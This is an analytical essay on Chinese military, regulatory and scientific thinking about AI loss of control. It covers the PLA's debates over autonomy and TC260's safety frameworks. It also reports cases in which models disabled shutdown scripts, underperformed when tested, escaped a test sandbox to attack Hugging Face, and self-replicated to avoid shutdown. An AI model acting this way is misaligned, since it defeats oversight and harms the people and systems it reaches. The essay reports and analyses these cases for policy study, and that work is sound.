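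Chinese writers have discussed the dangers of military AI for some time. Experts in CSET's sample most often argued that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation, or reduce the ability to retaliate. Bresnick found that some directly linked losing control of AI to escalation, while others thought fast cyberattacks could start a war because no country can fully defend itself against them. A few of the papers also discuss this risk in nuclear early warning. CSET also found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections.

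The 2026 RAND study seems to contradict this. Wang and colleagues found little in PLA publications about escalation or "uncontrolled AI agency", and they suggest that these may be blind spots. Their other possible explanations include the PLA discussing the subject only in classified journals or leaving it to civilian experts.

The choice of journals probably explains part of the gap. RAND's 16 journals include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, where an engineer writing about drone formations has little reason to discuss the outbreak of war. Bresnick, by contrast, concentrated on articles that discuss problems. Takagi's study of PLA Daily in 2023 lists loss of human control and unintended escalation among the risks that the newspaper's writers acknowledge. Xie's warning in the same newspaper about runaway systems and escalating conflict appeared in September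 2026, after the period RAND studied. Chinese officers do sometimes write about losing control, but the RAND finding suggests that the researchers closest to building these systems are publishing very little about it.

### How much to delegate

PLA writers who press for autonomy usually start by arguing that it is faster. They want to shorten the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Wang and colleagues report that in January 2025 Gao and Chen, from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, proposed a model in PLA Daily that resembles a delivery app. Commanders would publish a list of targets in real time without choosing who should strike them. Software would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and close the kill chain "autonomously".

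Another argument for autonomy is that an operator controlling many drones would not have time to review each strike. According to Wang and colleagues, Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones, which divided up tasks such as reconnaissance. If that operator had to approve strikes by 200 armed drones within one minute, he would have 0.3 seconds for each. A drone that needed permission also could not strike if jamming cut its radio link.

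The cautious writers reply with an argument about responsibility. *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* ("How Command Skill Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms"), published in PLA Daily in December 2026, lists the advantages of algorithms as fast calculation, pattern recognition and the processing of masses of information. According to the article, people understand complex situations, make value judgements and bear the final responsibility, and they are irreplaceable in decisions about war. This reasoning would apply even to a system that made no mistakes, because the system could not answer to a superior or a court for what it did.

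Lim counted 45 PLA Daily articles in 2018 that took the cautious position of giving the commander final authority or responsibility, and 153 in 2025. Articles that link AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so most of the increase may simply reflect the newspaper's greater coverage of the subject. The count also combines phrases such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility", which are compatible with very different amounts of supervision.

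In practice the writers disagree about whether a person should approve each strike, hold a veto, or set limits in advance, as in the loitering munition example. Approving each strike, known as having a "human in the loop", protects best against decoys if the person has the time and information to recognise them, but it gives up much of the speed that Gao and Chen want.

PLA Daily's discussions of autonomy also allow for a veto, or a "human on the loop". In Lim's account of them, commanders delegate limited autonomy but keep the authority to intervene. Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) summarises a PLA Daily article from New Year's Eve 2024 that assigns planning to people and execution to AI under human oversight, although news reports presented the article as a warning against relying on machines. A veto works only if the supervisor notices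 the problem in time and the communications link still functions. Machine speed can leave too little time to notice, and jamming can cut the link.

The most permissive writers would have people set the goals and limits in advance. Major General Zeng Haiqing of the Henan Provincial Military District has described cheap drones and unmanned vehicles that assign tasks among themselves according to the operation's objectives, then attack together to overwhelm the enemy. People would still control the machines' design, their mission and perhaps the area where they operate. But the swarm would fight with any errors in its training data or rules, and nobody would be there to correct them.

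Some writers hold more than one of these views. In a 2024 article that Wang and colleagues quote, Shi Haiming and two co-authors at the National University of Defense Technology expected swarms of unmanned systems to become the "main actors" in war. They also warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", presumably the United States, to intervene abroad. They evidently worry more about American autonomous weapons than about Chinese ones.

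Much of this remains theory. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of using AI to speed up combat decisions or coordinate groups of machines, with no concrete applications or published results. They treat the televised drone tests as a sign that work on these concepts has reached physical machines. Writers can easily promise that a human will decide everything, or that a swarm will decide for itself, because they don't yet have to keep either promise in a war.

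### The Party and the chain of command

The Communist Party demands absolute command of the armed forces, which complicates delegation to anyone. In a separate analysis of Chinese military writings, RAND (2026) found researchers who want the PLA to adopt mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. They argue that the volume of battlefield data will overwhelm a central headquarters. But Beijing prefers centralised control for political reasons, and RAND expects the PLA to adopt the idea unevenly and incompletely. Reluctance to let junior officers improvise might be expected to extend to autonomous drones.

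One could also argue the reverse, since software has no political ambitions or friends in other units and can carry the centre's instructions into situations where an officer would have to use his own judgement. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of the PLA's procurement requests. According to Lim, the same three wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may look to AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. The PLA itself calls its officers' shortcomings the "five incapables", which include being unable to judge a situation, make independent decisions or handle surprises.

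Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with software. Its articles based the case for human command on battle and responsibility more than 20 times as often as on Party control. He warns against reading too much into this ratio, because officers who defend the commander's role may also be protecting their own standing against political interference.

If people control a weapon mainly through its design and mission limits, whoever decides these takes over some of the authority officers used to have. The Party might welcome that, since it could supervise a few design offices more easily than thousands of officers in the field. But it would then depend on engineers to make the software do what the leadership intends, and an unpredictable model would undermine the Party's command just as a disobedient general would. Wang and colleagues found no articles on making military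 AI "politically reliable", and they suggest the PLA may assume it is reliable already.

The purge of senior officers has worsened these problems. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. By August, Lim writes, only two of the commission's seven members remained, Xi and an official whose career had been in discipline inspection. Lim argues that frightened officers will tell their superiors what they want to hear, and that decision-support software will take in these reports as data. New disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units falsify them. Yet Lim found no PLA Daily article that links false reporting under political pressure to the data that military AI depends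 on.

He cites no system that false reports have been shown to corrupt, so this remains a prediction. False reports would largely not affect a model that recognises ships in sensor images, but they could distort software that assesses whether brigades are ready to fight, because it would rely on the reports that officers have most reason to falsify.

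## Party leaders and regulators on general-purpose AI

PLA writers mostly worry about software misleading the PLA's own commanders. China's civilian regulators have also warned that a general-purpose AI system might gather resources for itself and compete with people for control. A Chinese AI safety framework first raised this possibility in September 2024, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Regulators have since cited reports of real models that resisted shutdown or broke out of tests, and Xi Jinping has taken up the theme of human control. But in September 2026 the minister of state security left runaway AI off his list of the technology's main dangers.

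### The framework from 2024 to 2026

The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, has issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 2.0 followed the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) on 15 September 2025, and the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
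|---|---|---|---|
| Where escape from human control appears | Last of the "ethical risks" | "Derivative" risks, with AI's wider effects on society | Faults in models, autonomous cyberattacks and derivative risks |
| Separate principle on preventing it | No | Yes | Yes, with agents singled out |
| Main remedies | Emergency controls in key sectors | Final human authority, circuit breakers | Monitoring, early warning, limits on what agents may do |
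| Grading of risk | The idea only | Five levels | Five levels |

In 2024 the committee addressed the subject in one sentence, warning that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The sentence follows a clause about changing views on employment, fertility and education, which suggests that the drafters saw loss of control as a distant social question. They also offered no real remedy. Their technical measures for ethical risks were filters against discrimination and emergency controls for AI in places such as government departments and critical infrastructure, with no explanation of how to stop a model from copying itself.

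Version 2.0 of the framework keeps almost the same list of behaviours but adds a trigger. AI might undergo a sudden "leap" in intelligence beyond what anyone expected, according to the passage quoted in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). If a system's abilities can jump, regulators may get no minor incidents to learn from before a serious one.

The drafters also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, and an appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that human control comes first in the appendix, which asks for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For "extreme situations", the drafters recommend circuit breakers and one-click control.

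Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the change a "major leap" in governance logic. In a commentary on the website of the Cyberspace Administration of China, he argued that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The change did broaden the demand for human control, because a principle applies to everything in the framework, unlike a single risk at the end of a list. But the demand was not new in 2025, since the first version already included an instruction for users in key sectors to make sure that AI remained "subject to human control". Although the regulator published Wang's commentary, it remains an outside expert's interpretation.

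The 2026 version is arguably a bigger change, because the committee now treats loss of control as something that already happens with existing models. TC260 lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the faults of models, along with hallucination. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and of others that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and entered real external systems. It names no company, but this last case fits the events of July 2026, when agents that the American company OpenAI was testing escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform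 for sharing AI models.

A system could behave in all these ways without being self-aware or wanting power. In a clause on cyberattacks, the committee says that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may independently form the intention to attack. Testers can already look for this in a model, but there is no agreed test for machine self-awareness.

Version 3.0 still includes the more distant fear. Its preface says that AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will escape human prediction and control.

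### Switches and grades

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when some measurement passes a limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it. Both work only if the system cannot interfere with them. The reports of disabled shutdown scripts in 3.0 are therefore evidence against one way of carrying out the advice in 2.0, which is to write the stop function in software that the model can edit. The stop function has to be somewhere the model cannot reach, for example with the company that supplies its computing power.

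An appendix to 3.0 tries to limit what an agent can reach. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, compares the appendix's requirements to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person has to approve high-risk operations. When an agent is retired, its operator withdraws its credentials and stops any processes still running. Under these rules, an agent that books business trips could read a calendar, but it would need someone's approval to pay for a flight and would have no password for the company's servers. The rules would contain many ordinary mistakes, but they would do less against a model that can find an unknown software flaw, because such a flaw may let it bypass the permissions.

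The grading scheme could also underrate models that are still in development. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, describes five levels, from low to "extremely serious". The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme fairly general, and the drafters leave regulators in each sector to adapt it. It should work well enough for a medical chatbot, which has a known purpose and a countable number of patients. A model still in its developer's laboratory has no public use and hardly any users, so it could score low on two of the three factors, yet OpenAI's agents escaped at that stage. How well the scheme handles such models will depend largely on whether a high score for intelligence alone can put them in the top grades.

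### Guidance and binding rules

All three versions of the framework are technical guidance. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the work on 2.0 with research institutes and companies, under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes 2.0 as a "technical document" of the standards committee. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0发布* (2026) reports that the committee brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, among others, for 3.0. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of 2.0. Their engineers know what is feasible, but the companies also have an interest in keeping the duties light.

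Guidance can still have some force. In a state television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said that companies do not have to obey the framework, but that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure them.

The rules on labelling AI-generated content grew out of version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework and are in force, but labels do not help anyone stop an AI agent that is out of control.

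The nearest thing to a rule on runaway agents is the policy that three agencies issued in May 2026. The agencies told developers to improve their ability to catch and stop improper behaviour, but it would be hard to prove that a company had failed to "improve". China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which would go further. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world, according to a longer version of the Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

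China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it creates no new binding obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In September 2025, TC260 published emergency response guidelines on how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents, but these are practice guidelines, not law. In August 2026, Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

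### How the leadership took up the language

Senior leaders were talking about AI risk before 2.0 appeared. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of China's seven most senior officials warned of unrestrained competition in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2025. That April, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body of about two dozen people, on AI. In July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned publicly that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. He may have told the Politburo the same thing, but the July speech does not establish that he did.

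By July 2026 Xi was asking the authorities to pay close attention to AI's "intrinsic and derivative" risks, in Reuters' translation. These look like the framework's own categories, and "derivative" risks had become a separate category only in version 2.0. A technical committee's vocabulary seems to have reached the president within a year. The preface to version 3.0 in turn quotes Xi's motto about AI "for the positive and for good."

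On 15 September foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to American researchers' warnings about human extinction. He said that China takes AI's inherent and secondary risks seriously and that governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. His remarks confirm that loss of control is now part of the official line, but we can infer little from them about how much he or his ministry worries about it.

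### Development and control together

Chinese officials treat faster AI development and safety as compatible. In 3.0 the committee calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and, in the same sentence, makes preventing risk both the starting point and the final aim. The first version contained the same pairing.

The argument behind this approach is roughly that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules, so regulators should work alongside developers, grade risks as they appear and match the response to the grade. On this view, dealing with problems early also protects innovation, because a company can fix a fault before it causes a scandal or a ban. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that regulatory sandboxes give innovators room to make mistakes and correct them, as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised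 trial of a new product, often under relaxed rules, and is unrelated to the sealed test environments, also called sandboxes, that models have escaped from.

Better control may well bring more customers, since few people would let an agent into their bank account if nobody could stop it. Chinese officials also see falling behind as a danger in itself. In 3.0, TC260 lists foreign export controls on chips and software among AI's inherent security risks, alongside flaws in the models. On that view, slowing down would reduce one risk but increase the risk of falling behind.

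The argument is strongest for small, reversible mistakes. A company can retrain a customer service bot that gives wrong answers. But correcting mistakes takes time, and 2.0 itself describes a leap in intelligence that would be sudden. The principles in 3.0 call for timely measures against risks to human survival but do not specify who could halt a model's development or what finding should prompt a halt. The phrase "development and control together" also gives officials no guidance for when the two conflict.

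Regulators themselves also say that controls are lagging. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre, said that China urgently needed routine expert testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safety guardrails. The strength of those guardrails directly affects whether a model can escape human control.

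Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can contain, according to the report in The Standard. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ on how to frame and rank them.

### The reaction to the Hugging Face attack

On 5 August, the Ministry of State Security published the most detailed official comment on the July attack, in a notice for the general public (国家安全部, 2026). The notice opens with imagined lines from the AI, including one in which the model says it would rather see the outside world than take an internal test.

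According to the ministry, OpenAI had switched off some safety limits to test how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model could hack. The model studied the test environment extensively to raise its score and found a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw nobody had yet discovered or repaired. It used the flaw to get onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face probably held data related to the test, and broke into a database containing the answers. The ministry says the model did this in tens of thousands of automated steps without human instruction. It presents the event as a real case of *shikong*, used here in the same sense as Western researchers' term "loss of control".

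The ministry then blames closed models, which users can run but not inspect. It argues that if such a model misbehaves, people get no warning, cannot stop it at the time and cannot find out afterwards what happened. It also stresses that investigators had to use a Chinese open-source model because leading American ones could not handle the malicious code. Reuters broadly confirms this account. Hugging Face said it had used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful.

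That is a fair point about investigating an attack, but openness would not have prevented this one. People can download an open model's parameters and still be unable to predict what it will do. In the same month as the ministry's notice, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 was more even-handed in 3.0, writing that outsiders struggle to audit the safeguards of closed models, and that users can strip the safeguards from open models, leaving developers unable to repair every copy at once.

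The advice at the end of the notice has little to do with the attack. The ministry tells people to avoid foreign AI tools of unknown origin, not to enter their identity or bank card numbers, and to check official announcements before believing AI answers about government policy. It tells officials to keep secrets out of online AI tools. Only the suggestion to give AI as few permissions as possible has much to do with runaway agents, and even that would not have protected Hugging Face. The ministry used an account of an AI escaping its developers to repeat its usual warnings about leaks, rumours and foreign software, though perhaps a leaflet for the public could not have offered more.

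### Chen Yixin's six risks

State Security Minister Chen Yixin went further in that direction on 13 September, in an article for a government magazine on internet affairs. He put political security first among six risks, writing that hostile forces were using deepfakes and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, which threatened China's political system and ideology, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in cyberattacks, and blamed Chinese users of foreign AI products for large data leaks. The fourth risk he listed was foreign technology controls.

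None of the six risks Chen lists is a machine escaping human direction. The fifth, the strain on social governance, comes closest, since he mentions opaque algorithms and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for automated decisions. The sixth, on warfare, reads more like a reason to build military AI than a reason to restrain it. He wrote that whoever can use algorithms to sense, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield, as quoted in etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026).

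Chen's remedies include the Party's overall leadership, better early warning and a platform for supervising AI security. He tied them to the national security reforms in China's 15th Five-Year Plan, according to Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026).

Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, read the article as a signal before Xi's September summit with Donald Trump that Beijing would not trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement, according to 世界新聞網's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*.

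Another possible explanation for Chen's list is that it reflects his ministry's work. The ministry hunts spies and subversives, and most of his six risks fall within that remit. TC260 released 3.0, which includes cases of models refusing shutdown, the day after Chen's article appeared. His own ministry had described a runaway model in August, so he almost certainly knew about loss of control when he left it out.

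### Controllable by whom?

Chen's article supports many foreign readers' suspicion that when Chinese officials ask for "controllable" AI, they may mainly mean AI that the Party can control. Sheehan and Singer found that the main reason for China's binding AI rules had been to control politically sensitive content, and that concerns such as privacy and discrimination had been secondary.

The framework treats loss of control separately from political and social risks. In version 1.0, TC260 warned in one clause that generated content could threaten "ideological security" and in another that AI could challenge the "traditional social order". A separate clause covers AI seizing control from humans. A model that answers every political question as a censor would wish could still violate that clause by copying itself onto an outside server. If a model wrote banned pamphlets on request but stopped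 whenever anyone told it to, it would violate only the clause on content. The passage on disabled shutdown scripts in version 3.0 does not mention politics, and a government concerned only with political content would have no reason to write it.

The two concerns overlap in places. In 3.0 the committee says that false or biased training data can damage the alignment of a model's values and even lead it to produce illegal content, so "alignment" in China partly means following the censorship rules. Wang Yingchun described the framework's bottom line as national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival together. According to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI in 3.0 also asks for respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These are diplomatic demands that a model could meet while ignoring all of its operator's instructions.

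The objection applies more to Chinese enforcement than to the framework. The Cyberspace Administration oversees both content and agents, but it has far more experience with content. If it inspects a new model with limited staff and time, inspectors are likely to address the political questions first, because they have established rules for them and a mistake there could end a career.

In February 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added a frontier safety category to its benchmark for AI models. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the category covers deception, loss of control and models' self-awareness. The original version of the benchmark covered content, resistance to attacks and safety in applications.

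Not every official adviser thinks this is urgent. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work) as a medium-to-low priority around the end of 2025, because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This was more than six months before OpenAI's agents got out, and they didn't need general intelligence to do it.

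## Chinese scientists and policy scholars on advanced AI

Several of China's best-known AI scientists would rank loss of control much higher than that think tank did. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, has called for attention to AI's "existential risks" to humanity. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. Other scientists think human-level AI is decades away, or that today's unreliable systems deserve more attention. The two groups disagree mainly about timing and priorities, since even the less worried scientists accept that very capable machines might not do what people tell them.

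### The case for catastrophic risk

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Yao said that AI, unlike traditional algorithm design, has no theoretical guarantees (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order, including lists nobody has tried. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a large language model, so developers test it on examples and hope it behaves the same way elsewhere.

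Testing works less well if the model can mislead the testers. Yao warned in June 2025 that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American advocacy group that chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate. If Yao is right, tests will be least reliable for the most capable models, which most need testing. A model could deliberately fail a test for dangerous abilities, and its developer would then release it, believing it was safe.

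Zeng focuses on why superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might harm people. In his Security Council briefing, published as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), he said that people "haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so may take decades. In a 2024 interview that MIRI quotes, he said it would see people as people see ants. Competition for resources could be enough to make it harm them, even without hatred. He does not think existing systems are close to this, and in the briefing he described them as information-processing tools without real understanding. In the short term, he fears that such tools will exploit human weaknesses with no grasp of life or death.

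These arguments strengthen one another. If engineers cannot prove that a system is safe, and tests may fail on a deceptive one, they need a remedy that does not yet exist. Zeng thinks finding it could take decades, while Yao thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) is arriving faster than people expected. Someone who finds each step only plausible could still want to start looking now, since a serious failure might leave nobody able to try again. The step about deception is the weakest, because Yao infers how future models will behave from a tendency that researchers have seen mostly in tests.

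Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now heads a research institute at Tsinghua, has used milder language. In 2023 he said it was crucial that governments and AI companies "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Xue Lan, a policy scholar and dean at Tsinghua, worries more about institutions. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he called existing AI agreements "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". Someone who thought catastrophe very unlikely could agree with both remarks. Zhang, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, have all signed joint statements that use much stronger language.

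### Red lines and how to verify them

The joint statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The table shows which of the five Chinese scholars above signed each statement. Its sources are IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the London meeting, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

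| Meeting | Main proposals | Signatories among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy on advanced AI | Yao, Zhang, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines, with registration of powerful models | All five |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety assurance, research on verification | Yao, Zeng, Xue, Fu |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety duties for developers, verifiable red lines, AI that is safe by design | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Fu |
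| London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Yao and Zhang, among others |

In Beijing, the signatories proposed that no AI system should do any of the following, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
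- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities, so a developer could break them by building a model that can copy itself, even if it never does. The rule on deception also helps enforce the others, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass tests meant to detect them.

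To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show, through tests or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

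The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Venice, addresses how one country could trust another's claims about AI safety. It proposes that developers prove to their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines, and that an international body set standards for verifying that each government enforces this. The Shanghai signatories again called for an international body, and for monitoring models before and after release.

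Verification is probably the hardest part. An auditor can inspect registered training runs but cannot easily rule out unregistered ones, and neither China nor the United States is likely to let foreigners search its data centres. The threat to close markets would be hard to carry out against the two countries that supply most of the leading models. Somebody would also have to decide when a system had increased its power "unduly".

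Some signatories came from outside academia. Zhang Peng, head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed in Beijing. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, signed in Shanghai. The statements do not commit these organisations to anything. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the red lines to them, but this is the organisers' own account, and the officials did not have to promise anything at the meeting.

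Zeng signed the Beijing list of red lines but later criticised it. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call the list "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory of how a catastrophe unfolds supports it. They divide a catastrophe into a triggering event, the resulting failure, and its growth into mass harm, and look for rules that could interrupt each stage. For example, an AI managing a power grid could distribute electricity under existing rules but not rewrite them without human permission. They also want to stop AI from helping anyone carry out mass surveillance or manipulation without consent, which the Beijing list does not cover. This proposal is notable because it comes from researchers at a Chinese state academy. But they allow exceptions for actions with "societal approval" and admit that terms such as "critical decisions" still need definitions.

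By 2026 the dialogues had shifted towards misuse by people. The London signatories warned that non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and mentioned loss of control among the challenges that would follow. They may have judged cyberattacks more urgent, but misuse is also easier to raise in Beijing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities still focus on information security and content, and judged that proposals framed around loss of control were unlikely to win support there.

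### Present failures, distant dangers and falling behind

Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control" of AI "while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", as quoted in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers. He meant that neural networks are fragile and hard to explain, and he pointed to biased algorithms and to fraud with deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, voices or videos. He called these "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern". He wants laws against deliberate misuse, and rigorous evaluation to prevent accidents.

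This is a serious challenge to Yao and Zeng, since engineers who cannot make a simple model reliable have little hope of controlling a superintelligent one. Work on present failures also gives quick results, because a bank can tell within months whether a new check has reduced fraud. But in 2022 Zhang dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons, and three years later Chinese regulators took that risk seriously in Framework 2.0. He has also argued that an intelligent machine needs "a certain degree of freedom and initiative", and that people can therefore never make it fully obedient. This brings him closer to Yao than his priorities suggest. He has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems.

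Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, comes nearest to calling the danger remote. He has consistently expected AGI around 2045. That is close to the most common answer, about 2050, in a 2021 survey that Zeng and colleagues cite, though the survey predates ChatGPT. Huang signed the Beijing red lines and a 2023 open letter in favour of a six-month pause in training the largest models. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that one should build a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear.

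Whether this is good advice depends largely on his forecast. If AGI is twenty years away, researchers have time to find out which defences work, but if Yao is right, AGI may arrive before they do. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also points out that Huang's own academy has not produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more to act on his own proposal, the "AI-45° Law", which calls for progress to follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability, so that neither gets ahead. However, there is no common unit for measuring the two, so a company could claim to be on the line whatever it did.

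Some Chinese experts connect the fear of falling behind to safety. Several people whom the Asia Society delegation met argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for safety testing. This is plausible, though a laboratory with more chips might well use them to train a bigger model. The delegation also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority.

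The scientists who warn of catastrophe have an official platform. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the government probably backs the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership's immediate priority is innovation.

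A further objection is that existential risk is a Western preoccupation. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese decision makers used to see the danger as less imminent than some Western researchers did. She links this to the fact that Chinese models then lagged behind American ones. A country that is behind can reasonably expect someone else to encounter a dangerous model first. Rebecca Arcesati, a China specialist at a German research institute, sees a difference in what people want to protect. She describes an essay in the Party's main theory journal that treats preserving human judgement as part of human control, whereas Western debates emphasise superintelligence. On that view, people could lose control to perfectly obedient machines by letting them do all the thinking. Both analysts are describing officials, and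 neither names a Chinese scholar who dismisses loss of control as a foreign idea, which would be hard to defend given how prominent Yao and Zeng are.

### Fudan's tests of self-replication

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have tested whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help. This matters because switching off one copy would not stop the others. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (December 2024), they reported that two systems succeeded. One ran on a Llama 3.1 model from the American company Meta, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the other on a Qwen 2.5 model from China's Alibaba, with 72 billion. They also reported that the systems could copy themselves to avoid being shut down, and could produce a chain of copies.

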